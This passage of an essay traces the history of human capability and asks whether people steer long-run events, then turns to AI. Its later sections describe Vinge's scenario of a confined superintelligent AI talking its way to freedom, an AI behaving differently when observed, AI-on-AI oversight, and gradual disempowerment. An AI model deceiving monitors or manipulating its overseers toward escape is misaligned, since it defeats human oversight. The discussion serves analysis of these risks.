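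The essay argues that people steer events well only on a small or medium scale, as when they put up a building or vaccinate a population. They seldom try to shape international politics fifty years ahead, and those who try often fail. The modern world, with its nuclear weapons, social media and changing climate, is probably not what people in the 1870s hoped to leave to their great-great-grandchildren.

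The essay gives three barriers to shaping the future: people understand little about the long-run effects of their actions, many care more about the near future, and even those who want the same thing find it hard to act together. These are matters of degree, since people have some foresight and sometimes cooperate. While the barriers remain high, much of the future depends on market forces and rivalry between states or companies, which nobody chose, and on laws and institutions that earlier generations chose and later ones cannot easily change.

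The American constitution shows how one generation's deliberate choices can limit the next. Its framers shaped the country's politics for more than two centuries. An amendment needs the approval of 38 of the 50 states, so the 13 least populous, home to about 4% of Americans, can block a change that everyone else wants.

### Factory farming

The essay cites factory farming as an example of a large outcome that nobody chose. The American chicken industry began partly by accident. In 1923 Cecile Steele, who kept hens for eggs in Delaware, ordered 50 chicks and received 500. She raised them for meat, sold them at a profit, and within three years had room for 10,000. Her neighbours copied her. Farmers learned that vitamin D let chickens live indoors, and later that antibiotics made them grow faster, while breeders produced heavier birds. When Canadian researchers raised old and new breeds on the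 same feed, a 1957 breed weighed 0.9 kg at eight weeks and a 2005 breed weighed 4.2 kg. Many birds' legs and hearts cannot easily support that weight.

People now slaughter about 75 billion chickens a year. Billions of animals came to live in crowded sheds without anyone deciding that they should, because shoppers wanted cheap meat and farmers who gave birds more room had higher costs than their competitors. Karnofsky calls factory farming the clearest case of industrialisation making the world worse, and he left animals out of his chart because they would make the overall trend too hard to judge.

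Crawford takes a different view, writing at The Roots of Progress that animal welfare is a luxury that technology and wealth make possible. Some Native American hunters drove whole herds of bison over cliffs. Many shoppers now pay extra for free-range eggs, and meat grown from cells may one day replace livestock. But people also use their wealth to buy more meat, and so far this effect has been much larger. Crawford values animals only because people feel sympathy for them, but factory farming is a problem even on this human-centred view, because many people dislike it and it continues anyway.

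Votes on the subject suggest that coordination is a large part of the difficulty. In 2018 about 63% of California's voters approved a ban on selling eggs from caged hens, when fewer than one in five American laying hens lived outside cages. Shoppers who buy cage-free eggs pay more and individually change almost nothing, but by voting together they can change the rule for everyone. Similar laws and promises by large food companies have since raised the cage-free share to more than 40%. People can evidently change a system that nobody designed, though most people have done little so far to change it for chickens raised for meat.

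### Whether coordination and wisdom keep up with power

Crawford argues that people, unlike animals and the weather, can make agreements and keep to shared norms because they can reason. He also says better communications help people respond to change. Together, these points suggest that coordination should get easier as tools and institutions improve. The eradication of smallpox is good evidence for this. The disease killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against it during the Cold War. The last natural case was in 1977.

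But there are also more parties to coordinate. The UN began with 51 members and now has 193. If every pair of countries had to negotiate separately, the number of negotiations would have risen from

51 × 50 / 2 = 1,275 to 193 × 192 / 2 = 18,528

A common forum avoids most of this work, which is a strong argument for institutions, but it cannot make countries want the same thing. Governments agreed to limit ozone-destroying chemicals much more easily than carbon dioxide, although they used similar institutions for both and had better communications for the climate talks. Such tools help most when people already have compatible aims and need only to find each other, check compliance or share costs.

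The astronomer Carl Sagan raised a more general worry in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) when he wrote that "we have become powerful without becoming commensurately wise". The Consilience Project's *Seeing the Bigger Picture* calls the current idea of progress immature because it ignores or plays down the scale of its side effects.

This complaint can mean that people choose bad things, or that their choices have results they did not intend. Bad choices do not refute the claim that agency has grown, since a reckless driver controls the car as much as a careful one does. Unintended results count against the claim because nobody chose them. People who burned coal in 1900, for example, had a great deal of agency over whether their houses were warm but almost none over the climate.

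Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of whether wisdom has kept up. Optimists can point out that no country has used one in war since 1945, and that the world's stock has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. Yet luck could explain much of this record. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the chance of avoiding one for 77 years would have been

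0.99^77 ≈ 46%

The absence of nuclear war is only weak evidence that people have managed the risk well. By some accounts, the captain of a Soviet submarine wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, dissuaded him. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range warheads expired in February 2026.

### Who would do the choosing

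*On the emergence of history's reins* uses the term "Choice Transition" for a change after which deliberate steering would determine which new forces shape the world. This would require a person, group or coalition with enough power to see such forces coming, care about the long run and act together, though not control over everything. The essay argues that the change will very probably happen eventually, partly because AI could improve foresight and coordination, but acknowledges that the world might grow more complex faster than people learn to understand it. It also argues that the change would probably be permanent, since whoever was steering could prevent any rival force from taking over.

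History gives some reason to doubt this. Early states usually broke up within a few generations, according to Scott. The Soviet Union, which had a detailed theory of where history was going, lasted 69 years. But no past regime had close to the foresight the essay describes, so these failures do not show that a better-equipped regime would also fail.

A Choice Transition could also leave most people with less agency. The essay quotes C. S. Lewis, who warned in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that if one generation could make its descendants whatever it pleased, those descendants would be "weaker, not stronger", however wonderful their machines. People could also lose agency to others in their own generation. The essay suggests that an immortal dictator or a democratic world republic, among others, might steer the future. Either could give humanity firm control over its future, but under the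 dictator most people might have less say over their lives than a farmer in an early kingdom who could still leave for the hills.

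## What drives the trend and what has interrupted it

Hardly anyone has deliberately steered the long-run course of the world, so the growth in what people can do needs another explanation. Scholars have proposed at least six causes: accumulated knowledge, fossil fuels, population pressure, a growing number of inventors, better institutions, and competition between societies. A good explanation must also account for the long periods when little changed and times when people lost skills.

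### Growth that speeds up

At 0.01% a year, Crawford's upper limit for stone age growth, the world economy would take about 6,900 years to double. It would take about 690 years at 0.1%, which he gives as a plausible rate for the farming age, and about 23 years at 3%, his typical industrial rate.

The early rates are rough, but growth must once have been slower. Crawford quotes a calculation by the economist Paul Romer at The Roots of Progress. Suppose that income per head was $40,000 in 2000 and had grown by 2% a year for a thousand years. In the year 1000 it would have been

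$40,000 / 1.02^1000 ≈ $0.0001

Nobody could have lived on that, so growth must have sped up at some point, but this doesn't show whether it did so gradually or in a few jumps.

Crawford thinks growth sped up gradually, because growth improves the means of growth. Better science leads to better instruments, which improve science. Bigger markets justify better transport, which makes the markets bigger still. He includes institutions in this process because people developed the corporation in the seventeenth century, the research university in the nineteenth and venture capital in the twentieth, partly to meet the needs of a growing economy. When people have few tools and little knowledge, each improvement makes the next only slightly easier. Toolmakers took most of three million years to increase the cutting edge they got from a gram of stone from about 10 mm to 25 mm.

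His main example is the threshing machine, which separates grain from the ear. English royal documents mention the idea in 1636, but farmers did not widely use it until the mid-1800s. The machine had to break open the husk without bruising the grain, which took precise workmanship. A medieval inventor would have had no machine tools, cheap iron, investors, patents or newspapers to advertise in. By the early 1800s, workshops set up to build steam engines could also build threshing machines. Even then, farm labourers who feared losing their winter work smashed hundreds of them in 1830.

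Crawford uses the same factors to explain why Europeans went without the wheelbarrow for over a thousand years. This is less convincing, because a carpenter can make a wheelbarrow from a wheel, two poles and some planks, and Roman carpenters built much more complicated carts. The feedback account explains why inventions that depended on many others came late, but not why simple ones did.

### Knowledge and coal

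The economic historian Joel Mokyr distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing why it works. People find it hard to improve a technique they do not understand. By 1810 the French confectioner Nicolas Appert could preserve food by boiling it in sealed jars, half a century before Louis Pasteur showed that microbes make food spoil. Canners still had to guess how long to heat each food until researchers in Massachusetts worked it out in the 1890s. Mokyr argues that European scholars and craftsmen increasingly shared both kinds of knowledge after 1600, so inventions kept leading to further inventions.

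China is the difficult case for this explanation. By about 1100, it had printing, gunpowder, the compass and large coal-burning ironworks, but no lasting industrial growth followed. Mokyr replies that China's civil service examinations rewarded mastery of old texts, whereas a European with unwelcome ideas could move to a rival state. He may be right, but then knowledge accumulates quickly only under certain institutions.

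Another historian, Tony Wrigley, emphasised coal. Before people burned it on a large scale, land had to supply food, fodder, fuel and most raw materials, so making more iron meant growing more trees and less grain. An acre of managed woodland yields about two tons of dry wood a year, which gives roughly as much heat as one ton of coal. By Wrigley's estimate, English coal did the work of 4.3 million acres of woodland in 1750 and 48.1 million in 1850. England has only about 32 million acres:

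48.1 / 32 ≈ 150%

By 1850, the English could not have replaced their coal with wood even if they had planted the whole country with trees. Wrigley's argument explains well why growth continued after 1800 instead of ending as earlier bursts had.

It explains the start of that growth less well. Miners around Newcastle had shipped coal to London since the Middle Ages without starting an industrial revolution, and Switzerland industrialised early with water power and hardly any coal. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds that world population began growing about four times as fast around 1700 and attributes this to fossil fuels. But few people outside Britain burned much coal in 1700. In China, where much of the increase happened, new crops from the Americas such as maize and sweet potatoes are a more likely cause.

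### Pressure, rules and rivalry

Ester Boserup argued that population growth leads farmers to shorten fallow, the time a field rests between crops. Farmers with plenty of land can burn a patch of forest, plant it for a year or two and leave it for twenty, which takes little work. As their numbers grow, they return to each patch sooner and have to weed, manure and plough. In the Machakos district of Kenya, the population grew nearly sixfold between the 1930s and 1990, yet farmers terraced the hillsides, reduced erosion and produced more food per person.

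However, Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, points out that incomes and the pace of invention rose together. If need were the main cause of invention, people should have invented less as they grew richer. Need seems to be a better explanation for why people adopt laborious methods they already know about than for where new methods come from.

Institutions such as courts, patents and limits on rulers can make it worthwhile to invest and invent. The division of Korea is the closest thing to an experiment on the effects of institutions. Korea was one country until 1945, and the North had most of the heavy industry, but South Korea's central bank now estimates that income per head is about thirty times higher in the South. This is strong evidence that institutions affect how well people use existing technology, but which institutions matter is less clear. Chinese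 output per head has grown more than twentyfold since 1978 under a single party that controls the courts, although the party began its reforms by letting farmers sell their surplus.

Morris treats culture as evolving. People can copy ideas from anyone, not just their parents, so culture changes much faster than genes. Groups that cooperate well tend to displace or absorb the rest. Competition can also make a society copy its rivals. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's leaders imported railways, factories and a modern navy, and by 1905 Japan had defeated Russia.

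But competition rewards the power to win, which is not the same as productivity or a good life. By Morris's figures, the population of the largest states grew thirtyfold between 1000 BCE and 1350 CE, while average incomes rose by less than half in the first 1,200 years and then fell somewhat. The Mongols conquered China, a far more productive society than their own, and Kremer's figures show China's population falling from 115 million in 1200 to 86 million in 1300.

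### Kremer's model of people and ideas

Michael Kremer's explanation starts from the fact that ideas do not wear out. Once someone has invented the plough, a million farmers can use the idea as easily as one. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will have twice as many ideas.

Kremer combined this with a Malthusian economy, in which extra output turns into extra people. With a fixed amount of land, set equal to 1, output is

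Y = A × p^α

Here A is the level of technology, p is the population, and α is between 0 and 1, so each additional worker adds less than the one before. Income per head is Y/p, or A × p^(α−1). People multiply when income is above some level y* and die off when it is below, so income returns to y* and the population settles at

p = (A / y*)^(1/(1−α))

Population therefore grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. If each person contributes g to the growth rate of technology, technology grows at the rate g × p, and so

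growth rate of population = g × p / (1 − α)

When the population doubles, its growth rate doubles too, and the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250:

1,000 + 500 + 250 + … = 2,000 years

The population would double infinitely many times within 2,000 years. Here is what this simple version predicts if 100 million people were alive in the year 1, next to the estimates Kremer used:

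| Year | Simple model, millions | Kremer's estimates, millions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 170 |
| 1000 | 200 | 265 |
| 1500 | 400 | 425 |
| 1750 | 800 | 720 |
| 1875 | 1,600 | 1,325 |
| 1950 | 4,000 | 2,516 |
| 1990 | 20,000 | 5,333 |

In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a similar curve to past populations and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They chose the exact day as a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. The world population on that date was about 8.3 billion.

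Across Kremer's estimates, which go back a million years, annual population growth was about 0.52 percentage points faster for each additional billion people. For the 3 billion people alive in 1960, this pattern implies growth of 1.6% a year, and the actual rate was about 2%. For today's 8.3 billion it implies 4.3%, but the actual rate is about 0.85%.

Kremer's fuller model explains why. People can have children only so fast, so incomes rise once technology improves quickly enough. Richer parents then tend to have fewer children, partly because their time is worth more and partly because they spend more on educating each child. Population growth peaked in the 1960s, though Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, finds that the 1960 formula held until the 1990s. The dates differ because the population was already above the formula's curve, which took about thirty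 years to catch up. The assumption that extra output always leads to more people failed, but the link between people and ideas could still be sound.

The evidence for that link is weaker than Kremer's close fit suggests. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel traced the early numbers and found that those for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He thinks a one-off jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. A commenter agrees that the early data are poor, but argues that they are too poor to favour either view and that growth since 1500 looks like continuous acceleration. Yakovenko's results fall between the two views, with steady growth until about 3000 BCE, slow acceleration until 1700 and much faster acceleration until 2000. Cold Takes'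 *A note on historical economic growth* describes a version of Garfinkel's view in which history has several "growth modes", each with its own rate. The dispute affects forecasts because a feedback process gives some reason to expect further acceleration, whereas a single jump does not.

Kremer also tested the idea on regions that rising seas cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. If larger populations have more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster, and by 1500 they had. The Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026, and their levels of technology followed the same order, with the small island of Tasmania last. Four regions would fall into this order by chance 1 time in 24. But larger regions also have more plants and animals worth domesticating, such as Eurasia's wheat, rice, cattle and horses. When Kremer set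 his model to match the Old World, it predicted less than a sixth of the estimated population density of the Americas.

### When people lost skills

Tasmania is also the best-known case of people losing skills. Archaeologists have found bone tools there in older layers but none from the last 3,500 years or so, and people stopped eating most fish at around the same time. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that the population was too small to keep difficult skills. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short by an amount a, but results vary, with a spread of b, and in a larger group of N learners somebody is more likely to surpass the master. The average skill changes each generation by

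−a + b × (0.577 + ln N)

so it improves only if

N > e^(a/b − 0.577)

If a is 8 times b, about 1,700 people are enough to keep a skill. A harder skill, for which a is 9 times b, takes about 4,600. Kremer puts the island's population at between 1,200 and 5,000, so people there could have kept simple skills and lost harder ones.

Critics reply that most people learn from parents and neighbours, not from the best craftsman on the island. Tasmanians may also have given up fishing because seals and shellfish provided more fat for less work, in which case they lost no agency. Kremer repeats a claim that they could not make fire, but later researchers doubt it because it comes from patchy colonial reports. He also notes that they probably invented a simple boat about 4,000 years ago. Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that small populations lose skills. Very small groups are clearly in danger,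 though, as on nearby Flinders Island, where the last people died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

The Late Bronze Age collapse happened in a much larger and better-connected region. Around 1200 BCE, palaces burned across Greece, the Hittite empire in what is now Turkey fell apart, and attackers destroyed the Syrian port of Ugarit. Historians blame some mixture of drought, earthquakes, invasion, revolt and broken trade routes. Greeks then stopped writing for about four centuries. Palace scribes had used their script, Linear B, almost entirely for accounts, so nobody needed it once the palaces were gone.

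Roman rule in Britain ended around 410 CE, and within a few decades people there had largely stopped making pottery on a wheel or building in brick and mortared stone. They still had clay and stone, but potters had depended on selling to soldiers and townspeople, who paid with coins that the state had put into circulation. Without the army and the taxes, too few customers remained to support specialists, and potters without work had no reason to train apprentices. In the 670s, the abbot Benedict Biscop had to bring masons and glassmakers from Gaul to build a monastery at Wearmouth.

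Each proposed driver implies something about such collapses:

| Driver | What one would expect | Greece after 1200 BCE | Britain after 410 CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Skills last once people have them | No: writing disappeared | No: wheel-made pottery mostly disappeared |
| Energy | Decline follows a loss of fuel | No sign of this | No sign of this |
| Population pressure | Fewer people farm less intensively | Perhaps: some people may have turned to herding | Partly: some ploughland became pasture |
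| More people, more ideas | Fewer people invent less | Unclear: ironworking and later the alphabet spread | Yes |
| Institutions | Skills that rely on the state vanish with it | Yes | Yes |
| Competition | The more productive society wins | No: rich palaces fell | No: poorer newcomers took over much of the country |

Institutions are the best explanation in this comparison, but they do not explain the recoveries, which drew on knowledge from other regions. Greeks adapted their alphabet from the Phoenicians, and Biscop's masons came from a region that had kept more of its Roman skills. In an interview, *Whether deep history says we're heading for an intelligence explosion*, Morris says that later collapses have been more abrupt but recoveries have been faster, because some region has always escaped collapse. He also says that the world is becoming a single experiment. A worldwide collapse,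 for example after a nuclear war, might leave nobody to learn from.

Books and computers now preserve far more knowledge than any palace archive did, but not all of it. In the 2000s American officials found they could no longer make Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads, because the plant had closed, most of the experts had left and there were few records of the process. Recovering it took years and tens of millions of dollars.

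### Fewer people and scarcer ideas

Even without a collapse, growth could slow because there would be fewer people to have ideas. Women in more than half of all countries now have fewer than 2.1 children on average, roughly the number that keeps a population steady. In South Korea the figure was 0.75 in 2024, which, if it lasted, would make each generation little more than a third the size of the last. Bret Devereaux, writing at ACOUP, cites the common expectation that world population will peak later this century at around 10.5 billion. Yakovenko predicts a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030, but the UN's estimate for 2026 is already higher.

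The economist Charles Jones worked out in 2022 what a shrinking population would do to the supply of ideas. In the simplest case, knowledge grows at a rate g when the decline begins, and this rate then falls in line with the population, which shrinks at a rate n. Adding up all future growth gives

final knowledge / initial knowledge = e^(g/n)

If knowledge initially grows 1% a year and the population shrinks 0.5% a year, knowledge levels off at e² ≈ 7.4 times its initial level. Living standards then stagnate while the population slowly shrinks toward zero.

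The limit is much lower if ideas also get harder to find. Write β for how strongly past discoveries slow down later ones. The ratio then becomes

(1 + β × g/n)^(1/β)

Jones uses a value of about 3 for β, which gives 7^(1/3) ≈ 1.9. Knowledge would not even double.

That value comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues. They measured research productivity in several fields by dividing the growth rate by the number of researchers. Engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by 2014 this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the number of researchers had to double in that time to keep growth steady.

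This measure treats the step from 2,000 to 4,000 transistors as equal to the step from 2 billion to 4 billion. That makes sense for economic growth, which people measure in percentages. But it understates how much each researcher adds to what people can do, because the later step adds a million times as many transistors.

In *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*, Crawford replies that individual fields may slow down but people keep opening up new ones. He thinks biology is especially promising because the number of possible molecules and genomes is enormous. In his feedback account, growth also pays for more researchers and better tools, so people can get better at finding ideas as ideas get harder to find. Chips fit this account, since they kept improving for decades even as further progress took more research effort. But that progress relied on a research workforce that grew much faster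 than the population, and such growth cannot continue forever.

Crawford also describes a slowdown in progress in The Roots of Progress. According to the economist Robert Gordon, American output per hour grew by 2.82% a year from 1920 to 1970 but by only 1.62% from 1970 to 2014. Over fifty years, output per hour would grow 4-fold at the earlier rate and 2.2-fold at the later one. Crawford was sceptical at first but came to agree that progress had slowed, and he sees no advances in manufacturing, energy or transport since 1975 to match those of the previous century. His feedback account does not easily explain the slowdown, because Americans had more researchers, more capital and better instruments after 1970 than before.

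He somewhat overstates the slowdown in energy. Engineers had working solar cells in the 1950s, but the price of solar panels has fallen by more than 99% since the mid-1970s, which matters more to most people than the original invention did. Scholars disagree about whether the slowdown will last. The economist Tyler Cowen expected it to end within about twenty years, and the investor Peter Thiel blames a culture that has become afraid of risk. Gordon thinks some earlier gains could happen only once, such as those from women entering paid work and most people finishing school.

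Some places can still make those gains. Only about one person in a thousand worldwide works as a researcher, and many talented people in India and Africa never get the chance to become one. If the share doubled while the population fell by a third, the world would still have a third more researchers than before. Falling birth rates are therefore unlikely to stop progress within the next few decades, but they make long-run progress much less certain.

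### Resources and climate

Running out of materials seems a less serious danger. Crawford argues that knowledge creates resources, since a substance becomes a resource only when somebody finds a use for it. Nitrogen in the air, for example, was useless as fertiliser until Haber learned to capture it. Devereaux notes that 8.2 billion people have not run out of metal ores, coal or oil, and he expects renewable energy to give each person more power at the population peak than they have now.

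Knowledge cannot replace every resource, though. Plants need phosphorus, which has no substitute. Known reserves of phosphate rock would last about 300 years at the current rate of mining, so running out is not an urgent problem. But farmers in parts of India and the American Great Plains are already using up groundwater that will take centuries or longer to refill, and better irrigation can only slow the depletion.

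Energy use also has a distant physical limit. If it grew by 2.3% a year, it would rise tenfold every century. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so energy use would match the sunlight in

log10(120,000 / 20) ≈ 3.8 centuries

The waste heat would make the planet unlivable well before then. Energy use on Earth therefore cannot keep growing as it has over the last two centuries for another four centuries, though people could still become more capable by using energy more efficiently, as they have with lighting.

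Devereaux expects climate change to slow the improvement in living standards rather than reverse it, and most economic projections agree. But these projections are least reliable for extreme warming, which nobody has experienced, and an average can hide large losses in hot, poor countries. Crawford's argument about resources also applies less well to climate change. When a material runs short, its price rises, which rewards anyone who finds a substitute, but in most of the world releasing carbon dioxide still costs nothing.

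### How much of the rise anyone intended

Morris says that people's intentions and choices drive cultural evolution, but nobody directs the process as a whole. Newcomen wanted to pump water out of mines, not to end the Malthusian economy. Most of the rise in human capability was a by-product of people solving their own problems.

The share of the trend that people intended has probably grown. In the early seventeenth century the English philosopher Francis Bacon urged people to pursue discovery deliberately, and cited gunpowder, the compass and printing as proof that it could succeed. Governments and companies now spend more than 2% of the world's output on research. Some research has been aimed at the essentials. In the 1960s India's government imported high-yielding wheat, bred in Mexico by Norman Borlaug and his colleagues, to end the country's reliance on foreign grain. India's wheat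 harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

Birth rates fell mostly without a plan of this kind. China and a few other countries forced parents to have fewer children, but births fell just as far in many places where couples decided for themselves. Contraception and schooling gave women much more control over their lives. Their combined choices may eventually leave the world with fewer people and fewer new ideas, which hardly any of them intended.

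## Whether artificial intelligence would continue or end the trend

A shrinking population would matter less for progress if machines could also produce new ideas. Artificial intelligence (AI) already writes software and proves theorems, and it may eventually do most kinds of research. It could give people much more control over food, energy, goods and travel, or it could take over the decisions about them as well as the work.

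### Machines that do research

Karnofsky set out this prospect in 2021, in Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*. He begins by arguing that present growth cannot last long on a historical scale. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 10,000 years, about as long as people have farmed, its size would multiply by

1.02^10,000 ≈ 10^86

The galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support more than 10^16 economies the size of today's. It is hard to believe that people could get so much value out of each atom, even though output can grow without using more matter, as when someone writes a better song.

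So growth at this rate is temporary, but it could fade, as in Jones's model of a shrinking population, instead of speeding up. Karnofsky's case for acceleration rests on feedback like that in Kremer's model, where more people had more ideas and those ideas supported more people. That feedback stopped when richer parents began to have fewer children. AI that automates research would restore it, because people could spend extra resources on running more AIs to do research.

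Ideas do get harder to find. Jones's value of about 3 for β means that knowledge grows steadily only if the number of researchers grows three times as fast. Human researchers cannot multiply like that for long. But the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a report from a research group that tracks the industry. If chips could stand in for researchers, and their number kept tripling every year, knowledge would grow at a rate of

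ln(3) / 3 ≈ 0.37 a year

It would then double in under two years, compared with about 70 years at 1% a year. This is a generous estimate, because field trials of a new wheat take a season however capable the researcher is, and the stock of chips can't triple every year for long. But the estimate still shows why Karnofsky thinks this century could matter more than any other. He thought people would more likely than not develop such AI before 2100.

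The old loop needed people at every step, since they ate the extra food and had the ideas, but the new one would not. Capability would grow whatever the AI was trying to achieve, but human agency would grow only if the AI pursued goals that people had chosen. Karnofsky warns that things could go wrong very quickly if the AI's goals differed from people's.

### Vinge's two claims

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought people would lose control. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called its arrival the Singularity. He expected this intelligence to come from computers, but also considered networks, links between people and machines, and improvements to the human brain.

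Vinge argued that intelligent machines would design still more intelligent ones in ever less time, so change would become a runaway "beyond any hope of control". He compared this with the arrival of human thought. People can test a plan in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can test a new kind of body, and he expected the machines to be faster still.

He also claimed that such a machine would not be people's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". That claim could be true even if progress were slow, and a machine that improved very fast could in principle remain obedient.

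Crawford's cases of successful adaptation, such as the ozone layer, address only the claim about pace, because they concern how soon people noticed a hazard and how quickly they dealt with it. Although companies sometimes misled investigators, CFCs behaved the same whether or not scientists were measuring them. An AI with aims of its own might behave differently when observed, so even a perfect record with matches, radium and influenza would be little evidence of whether people could control it. Crawford also argues that AI is well suited to helping people cope with the changes it causes. That is a good answer to the worry about pace, but it assumes that the AI is trying to help.

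Vinge's comparison with rabbits is weak support for his second claim, because rabbits did not design people or decide how to train them. Greater ability does not rule out service either, since surgeons serve patients who know far less medicine than they do, though courts and hospitals can punish a bad surgeon and patients can choose another one. Natural selection may be a closer comparison. It shaped people to leave descendants, but they invented contraception. Engineers, unlike natural selection, can look ahead, so AI need not escape its makers' aims in the same way. But training an AI to do well by some measure does not guarantee that it will share their goals.

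The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested confining such machines and using only their answers. Vinge asked readers to imagine that captors who think a million times more slowly have locked them in a house. Each day that passed for the captors would give the prisoner

1,000,000 / 365 ≈ 2,700 years

in which to devise "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. The captors could refuse any advice they did not fully understand, but then they would get little use out of their prisoner. Vinge thought built-in rules had a similar drawback. Rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

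For the same reason, he thought that laws against such machines would only mean that someone else built them first. Yet he also wrote that "we are the initiators" and can choose starting conditions that make a good result more likely. These claims seem hard to reconcile, since competition that defeats laws and safety rules would also tempt people to skip the safer starting conditions.

### Losing influence without a takeover

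Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control even if AI never jumped ahead suddenly or plotted against anyone. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees this.
2. They do so partly because people vote, shop and campaign, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought.
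3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a rich company lobbies for laws that make it richer.
6. People may end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

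Consumers do about 70% of the spending in the American economy, and about 60% of national income pays for work. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to one that lets AI decide faster. People will also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes the change harder to reverse. In culture, harmful ideas have tended to die out with the communities they ruined, but AI could go on spreading them.

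States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that get their revenue from oil and so depend less on their citizens, who tend to have less say in government. Police and soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and machines doing their jobs might not refuse.

The American voting age only partly fits their argument. In 1971 the United States lowered it to 18, after campaigners argued that men old enough to fight in Vietnam were old enough to vote. The need for soldiers helped 18-year-olds win the vote, but they kept it when the draft ended two years later. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, probably because it had been one for decades. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments look after them well because they vote in large numbers. However, pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and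 what happens when hardly anyone is needed remains untested.

Horses had no rights to protect them when tractors and cars replaced them, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960. Butler expected machines to treat people well because they would need human labour, but Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear.

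One objection is that people have adapted to losing work to machines before. Most workers once farmed, and the great majority of Americans who no longer do can still buy food because they found other ways to earn money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines replaced particular tasks, whereas AI might do the new jobs as well. People's ability to keep earning a living therefore depends largely on whether there will always be enough work that only people can do, or that customers insist on having people do.

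People could lose influence while growing richer. Suppose that people direct 99% of the economy and their part grows by 3% a year, while AI systems direct the other 1%, which grows by 30% a year. After 30 years, people's share would be

(0.99 × 1.03^30) / (0.99 × 1.03^30 + 0.01 × 1.3^30) ≈ 8%

People would have 2.4 times as much to spend as before. They would have more choice about dinner and holidays, but much less say over what happens to land, rivers and cities. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The disempowerment could become absolute if AI-run companies outbid people for land and energy, because even food could then become too expensive.

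Governments could tax AI and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. In the model of Scott's early kingdoms, farmers could limit what a ruler took by threatening to leave, because the ruler would lose their harvest. A ruler whose machines grow the grain would lose nothing if the farmers left. Votes and courts would have to protect people even though the state no longer needed their work.

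*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI will progress without interruption. War, scarce chips or a lack of money could well interrupt it, which would give people time to respond. But if people had already stopped learning to do the work, an interruption would leave them in the position of the Britons who lost their potters when Roman rule ended.

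### People as managers

In a direct reply to Kulveit and colleagues, Crawford predicts that people will move up into management. A programmer would lead a team of AI programmers, and a writer would edit AI journalists. Many more people could run a company, because they would have no staff to recruit or quarrels to settle. If AI became good enough to serve as chief executive too, people would still own the company. He expects that humanity would then act as a board of directors for the world, setting goals and judging results.

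He relies on AIs to check one another, since people could not review so much work. One AI can write code and another test it, or several can answer the same question and argue before a panel of AI judges. He also wants regular audits and AIs that report wrongdoing, and he wants people to challenge the advice they get and replace models that serve them badly.

In *As we may vibe*, Crawford (2026) describes trying the manager's job himself. He directed Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software, to make a to-do app, a monitor for his organisation's websites and an arithmetic game for his young daughter, and left the coding to it. This was a clear gain in agency for a busy parent who had not had time to program for years.

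But with three or four agents at work, reviewing and directing them took all his attention, which amounts to 15 to 20 minutes for each hour an agent worked. Someone with 100 assistants working day and night, and eight hours a day to supervise them, would have

(8 × 3,600) / (100 × 24) = 12 seconds

for each hour of an assistant's work. Other AIs would have to do almost all the checking.

Crawford also noticed that the agent was not writing automated tests, a very basic practice. He could spot this because he had spent almost twenty years in the technology industry, and he doubted that people without such experience could make an app of any complexity. If beginners no longer write code, it is unclear where the next generation of experienced managers will come from. He expected teams of agents to need much less expert direction within a year or so. Clients could then use them without his experience,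 but would not notice if tests were missing.

How well AIs can check one another depends on how different they are. If each of three checkers misses 10% of errors, and they miss them independently, all three miss only

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

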